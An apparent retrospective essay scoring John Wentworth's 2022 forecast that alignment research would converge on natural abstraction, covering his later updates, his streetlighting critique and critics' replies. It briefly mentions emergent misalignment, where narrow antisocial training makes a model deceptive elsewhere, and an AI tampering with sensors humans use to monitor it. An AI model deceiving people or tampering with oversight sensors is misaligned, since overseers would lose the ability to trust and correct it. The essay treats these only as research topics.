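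Reading and writing internal representations became more common. Steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to alter its behaviour, had about 20 staff in 2023 and 20 to 100 in 2025. Another 50 to 100 people worked on monitoring concepts inside models. But Wentworth predicted more discussion of complete alignment strategies built on such tools. Arb Research describes steering as a lightweight supplement to fine-tuning that adds one more layer of defence. That is a far more modest aim than replacing an AI's goal.

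The part of the prediction that failed most clearly was the shift away from elaborate training schemes. Researchers kept working on debate, in which AIs argue before a judge, and on having weak models supervise stronger ones. They also invented new schemes, such as inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to treat misbehaviour as normal.

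Some of the newer training methods are simpler than the ones Wentworth complained about, but they still shape a model from the outside. For example, developers write values and rules in ordinary language and train a model to follow them, or they remove harmful material from its training data.

Wentworth's prediction about alignment targets was more accurate. He expected more discussion of which targets a network can naturally express, and discussion of targets did increase. In 2025 Arb Research listed 11 outputs on written specifications of how models should behave and 19 on corrigibility. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the major funders of the work on specifications. But companies mostly write these documents by deciding what they want from a model, whereas Wentworth wanted researchers to find out first which targets fit the model's own concepts.

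Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to that. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations, which suggests that the network itself groups these behaviours together. Arb Research says one aim of this work is to find and preserve the model's "correlated representation of the good". If a network has a usable concept of good behaviour, that concept might be the kind of target Wentworth was looking for. The 17 outputs on the subject came after his deadline, but claim D set no date of its own for this consequence.

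### Scoring the 40%

A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Wentworth gave Claim C a 40% chance and it failed, so his score is 0.4² = 0.16. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. If the field had converged, Wentworth would have scored 0.36.

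Wentworth gave the claim a 40% chance of coming true, so its failure alone is weak evidence about his calibration. A critic who gave it a 10% chance would have put the probability of a miss at 90%, compared with Wentworth's 60%, so the miss favours the critic by only 3 to 2. To test whether Wentworth's 40% forecasts are well calibrated, someone would need to collect many of them and check whether about four in ten came true.

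## How Wentworth and others judged the prediction afterwards

Wentworth never scored his 40% forecast, but in December 2024, just as its deadline passed, he gave up the hope behind it. He blamed the incentives in alignment research and the kind of people it recruits. Many researchers disputed that account, and some doubted that the field had ever shared the bottleneck he described.

### 2023: an unanswered question

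In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth restated why he thought abstraction was a bottleneck for so many approaches to alignment, but he did not say whether other researchers were moving towards it. For instance, describing how agents reproduce first requires a precise way to say that one thing is a copy of another, and he thought finding one was about 80% of the work. He also guessed that 60 to 80% of philosophy consists of working out exactly what people mean by ordinary concepts, so on this view anyone who thinks alignment has to wait for better philosophy is largely waiting for a theory of abstraction.

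Wentworth warned interpretability researchers that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing something into parts. Researchers often decide in advance that a network's unit of meaning is a neuron, a direction in its activity or a component of a weight matrix, because these are easy to measure. They then find that each unit responds to several unrelated things, and many conclude that networks are hopelessly messy. Wentworth thought the mess came from the choice of unit. Describing a network as a decision tree would take a ridiculously large tree, but the tree's size is little evidence of how complicated the network is. He wanted researchers to work out the natural units from the network and its training environment, and he considered how to do that a central question about abstraction.

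One commenter doubted that there would be common units. Fish fins and dolphin flippers do similar jobs, but a fin is a row of parallel rays moved by muscles in the body, while a flipper contains finger bones inherited from the dolphin's land-dwelling ancestors. Evolution strongly favoured some sort of paddle in both animals, but favoured a particular design much less strongly. If training works the same way, two networks could do the same job with quite different parts. Another commenter could not see how anyone would begin to express helpfulness in the mathematical form Wentworth wanted, and saw no reason to trust that approach over comparing language models directly with human brains.

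Wentworth also knew less about interpretability than his forecast might suggest. A year after predicting that the field would soon take up his problem, he was asked about dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and said he hadn't paid it enough attention to answer confidently. He thought it might be basically right, but he worried about arbitrary design choices and what the resulting features were supposed to represent.

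Another commenter reminded Wentworth that he had suspected the field of converging on a paradigm and asked how the convergence stood now. By May 2024 he had not replied. In the post itself, though, he could think of only two parts of his programme that other people could usefully take on. One was finding a goal structure that would get around MIRI's old results against corrigibility, and the other was applying singular learning theory to neural networks. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of which solutions a learning system tends to settle on. He thought nearly all other useful work had to wait for progress on abstraction. If he was right, there was so little for other researchers to do that it is hard to see how hundreds of them could have converged on his problem within two years.

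His idea of how to influence AI companies had also changed, and it no longer required anyone else to converge. In 2022 he had hoped that the companies would go along with a field that agreed on what to do. Now he and David Lorell planned to build a product that controlled a network through its internals and worked so much better than prompting that the companies would rush to copy or buy it.

### 2024: giving up on a paradigm

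In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build the product, an image editor, on top of a standard image-generating network. Users would edit natural latents inside the network. These ought to match human concepts, so an edit should feel like changing a thing in the picture. They took the easiest and hackiest option at every step, hoping that it would work or that its failure would teach them something. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth called the project a "pretty major mistake".

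A commenter pointed out that in 2022 Wentworth had reported good results from a calculation on an image network. Wentworth explained that the earlier network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that the new results were about equally good, but his standard had risen. In 2022 he was satisfied if an edit moved anything in any natural way, and now he wanted to move one person's head. The encouraging practical result in the 2022 Update was therefore more modest than it sounded, and two years later he had not clearly improved on it. He also spent a few weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, which produced nothing notable.

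At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that much of his earlier optimism had come from expecting alignment to become paradigmatic soon, and that he had "largely given up on that hope". He put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". In 2021 he had given his own plan better than even odds. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but he had clearly become less optimistic. He and Lorell would do more of the work themselves and rely on fewer people, working on narrower projects. They estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought working with Lorell had already tripled his own productivity, so another gain of that size seemed plausible to him, though not easy.

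Whether Wentworth and Lorell had enough time depended on OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3. Wentworth's best guess was that people were overexcited about them. If so, he thought AI capable of improving itself was perhaps ten years away, and an AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected self-improving AI in two to three years, and people would have to hand much of alignment research over to AI. No AI winter came in 2025 or 2026, which is some evidence against the pair having a decade to work.

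Wentworth also called interpretability's focus on language models a mistake. When someone suggested that he learn from artificial life and computational biology instead, he answered that those fields had hardly any theory to learn from, though he acknowledged that he might just not know about it.

### 2025: two ways into the problem

By the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were dividing the study of natural abstraction into two "prongs".

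In the territory-first prong, researchers start from the physical world and ask what makes one summary of a system better than others for any observer. One example is a gas in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even a superintelligence with very slightly imperfect measurements soon loses track of them. After that, its predictions can depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The argument requires almost no assumptions about the observer's mind, so humans and AIs should describe the gas in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents is part of this prong.

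In the mind-first prong, researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of real physical systems, find out what each network represents and in what form, and look for patterns that all the networks share. The aim is to discover how networks in general pick up structure from their data. Researchers could then look inside a network to learn which abstractions the world contains, without knowing them beforehand. In 2023 Wentworth had hoped that the two prongs would meet in a "grand theorem" matching structures inside trained systems to natural abstractions outside them. Two years later the mind-first prong was still far from solved.

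Work on the mind-first prong would count as interpretability, but Wentworth and Lorell considered most of what people call interpretability "not particularly relevant" to it. This assessment is the nearest Wentworth has come to judging claim B, that interpretability researchers were quickly approaching his problem, and it counts against the claim.

One commenter questioned singular learning theory, a tool that Wentworth and Lorell expected to need for the mind-first prong. The basic version of the theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of a network. Real training only moves from one setting to a nearby one, so the solutions it finds depend on the route. For example, a network might have to learn that the answer depends on whether a few particular bits, hidden among many others, add up to an odd number. Knowing only some of those bits doesn't improve its guesses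 at all, so gradual training gets no signal that it is getting closer and in practice never finds the rule. A law about what networks learn would then have to account for how they learn as well as what is in the environment.

Wentworth writes these updates around the end of the year, so one for 2026 was not yet due in early December.

### His explanation: looking where the light is

*The Field of AI Alignment*, which Wentworth posted in December 2024, gives his reasons for losing hope. It begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth claimed that most alignment researchers do the same, choosing easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He linked to older arguments instead of trying to prove this, apologised for being unfair to the people he was describing, and explained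 how the field had reached this state.

Wentworth's main explanation is that the field selects for researchers who work on easy problems. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. Bob picks debate, gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Everyone can see his results, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes people safer. As this repeats across many researchers, the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth admitted that the same selection would happen if the easy problems were also the right ones.

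He thought something similar happened at the AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI consults two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views might just permit it, and adopts the second thinker's views as company policy.

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers lean towards easy problems, so Wentworth added a psychological account. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, is studying latent knowledge when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, for example on the grounds that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem.

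Wentworth believed that people with enough technical background do see somewhere to start. He thought this required roughly the background of a physics postdoc, but that the field mostly recruited ordinary science and engineering undergraduates through university effective altruism clubs. He proposed bringing in physicists and keeping them mostly apart from the existing field, with ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as his model.

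This account conflicts with the reasoning behind the forecast. In 2022 Wentworth expected interpretability researchers to turn to abstraction because they could test their ideas on real networks and get quick feedback. Bob also gets quick feedback, but it keeps him on the wrong problem. Wentworth did not discuss the change, but if his 2024 account is right, quick feedback, one of his main reasons for expecting convergence, is closer to a reason against it.

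### The replies

Some comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* support Wentworth. One commenter, who had recently stopped grinding out papers, thought almost all junior researchers had an incentive to do it for too long. This commenter would have stopped sooner without short grants that require visible progress. Another, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years, found that the vast majority worked on comfortable, legible problems. A third noted that BlueDot, which runs a popular introductory course, had dropped its module on the theory of agents. These are impressions, but they come from people in different positions and fit the selection story.

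Wentworth's account of recruitment held up less well. A commenter with figures from MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, reported that only about 20% of its participants in roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth as a source of applicants, behind sources including personal recommendations, posts on X and an online course. Some of those applicants may have first heard of alignment at a student club years earlier, so the figures don't fully establish where people come from, but they do show that Wentworth's picture of a field staffed by typical undergraduates was wrong for one of the main routes into the field.

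Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that much of the work was streetlighting but thought Wentworth was holding the field to an impossible standard. He argued that most work in any field is poor and that a few people make progress anyway. Gao compared alignment with the development of language models. For years, specialists in language insisted that neural networks picked up only its surface, and the early papers on scaling got little attention. Those papers turned out to be the important work, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, and that most popular alignment research will no longer apply once the rest of the problem has changed.

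When Gao suggested that interpretability might last, Wentworth largely agreed. He found its culture much closer to that of the field he wanted and said that, given about ten times as much time as there seemed to be, it was "plausibly on track to handle the core problems". This judgment is much kinder than the post suggests. He was disappointed mainly by interpretability's speed and its choice of questions.

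Other replies disputed the premise that everyone knows what the hard problems are. One commenter noted that theorists' lists of the core hard problems all differ, and that Christiano had listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's. A researcher can waste as many years on the wrong hard problem as on an easy one. Another commenter denied that anyone had shown eliciting latent knowledge or debate to be hopeless, since the known objections concern worst cases and do not rule out a workable patchwork of methods. A third held almost the opposite view to Wentworth's, considering the theory of agents ungrounded and saying that alignment researchers' biggest mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real models.

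The theorists Wentworth admired were divided, and even some whose research was close to his did not accept his account of other people's work. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, parodied the post, accusing Wentworth of dismissing work he had not followed closely. He thought attacks like Wentworth's made it harder to win support for theory. Adam Shai of Simplex, one of the few interpretability groups that start from the structure of the environment, wrote that people who disagree with the mainstream should demonstrate something better. He credited the mainstream with finding latent variables in networks that actually exist.

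LessWrong users reviewed the post again in the site's vote on the best writing of 2024. One reviewer gave it a negative score and thought much of the supposed streetlighting was sensible prioritisation. Another objected to armchair psychologising about opponents. A third found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

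### Other explanations for where the field went

The simplest alternative explanation is that language models made much useful work possible. Researchers in 2022 had few capable systems to study, but a couple of years later they could test training methods, deception and oversight on models that millions of people used. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critic of Christiano's mathematical approach argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected alignment to progress the same way. A commenter on the postmortem made the historical case by quoting the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics.

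Under both this explanation and Wentworth's, researchers go where they can make visible progress, so the two predict nearly the same behaviour. They differ over whether that progress will matter later. Wentworth feared that it wouldn't, even without another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If an AI comes to work like a society of models talking to one another, knowing how one model handles text may reveal much less about what the system does in the world. Counting researchers can't settle the disagreement, which would require seeing which findings from the models of 2023 and 2024 still help with much stronger ones.

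Hiring at AI companies probably explains much of the field's size and shape. The largest group in the yearly surveys trains models on their outputs, and companies need that work for their products whatever they believe about alignment. One commenter thought the incentives around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, were about as central as anything Wentworth had described. But company hiring can't explain why independent interpretability researchers, who were free to take up his question, mostly chose not to.

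The most likely reason in their case is that they did not think abstraction was their bottleneck. They had heard the argument, and many were making progress by their own standards without a general theory of concepts. Wentworth could reply that they were streetlighting, or working on easier problems instead of the important ones. But he could say the same of any researcher who disagreed with him, so the reply isn't evidence that he was right about the bottleneck.

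### What outside readers made of it

The earliest outside judgments, starting with the LessWrong moderator's, were favourable. Two months after the 2022 Update, Peter McCluskey wrote in *Review of AI Alignment Progress* that he saw more signs of decent progress in interpretability than he had expected, and that he thought it mattered more than it had seemed to a few years before. He was most encouraged by experimental evidence that language models may have simple internal representations of whether a statement is true, which is close to what Christiano was looking for. But he also thought interpretability depended heavily on results from systems resembling AGI, and he noted that a language model has no separate place where someone could insert a new set of goals. McCluskey was commenting on interpretability's progress and did not say that its researchers were taking up Wentworth's problem.

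By the end of 2025, readers were more critical of the theory that Wentworth had expected the field to converge on. One commenter compared him to the philosophers Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few observations to the most general principles. The commenter, who had spent some months studying how language divides up the world, thought natural latents lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular rigid object and the general concept of a tree. They thought it would be better to study many particular words closely and generalise slowly. They also doubted that AIs would naturally share concepts such as love or humour, which may depend on having a human kind of mind.

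A second commenter agreed, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The commenter estimated that at least 1,000 people, and perhaps 10,000, had already contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had, and that most of the work remained. If that is roughly right, abstraction is too large and varied a subject to be a single bottleneck that one theory could clear.

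Both respected Wentworth and had read his work, but neither wanted to join his programme. The first ranked him third among alignment philosophers, after Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, and the second thought he was very probably in the top ten for understanding of alignment.
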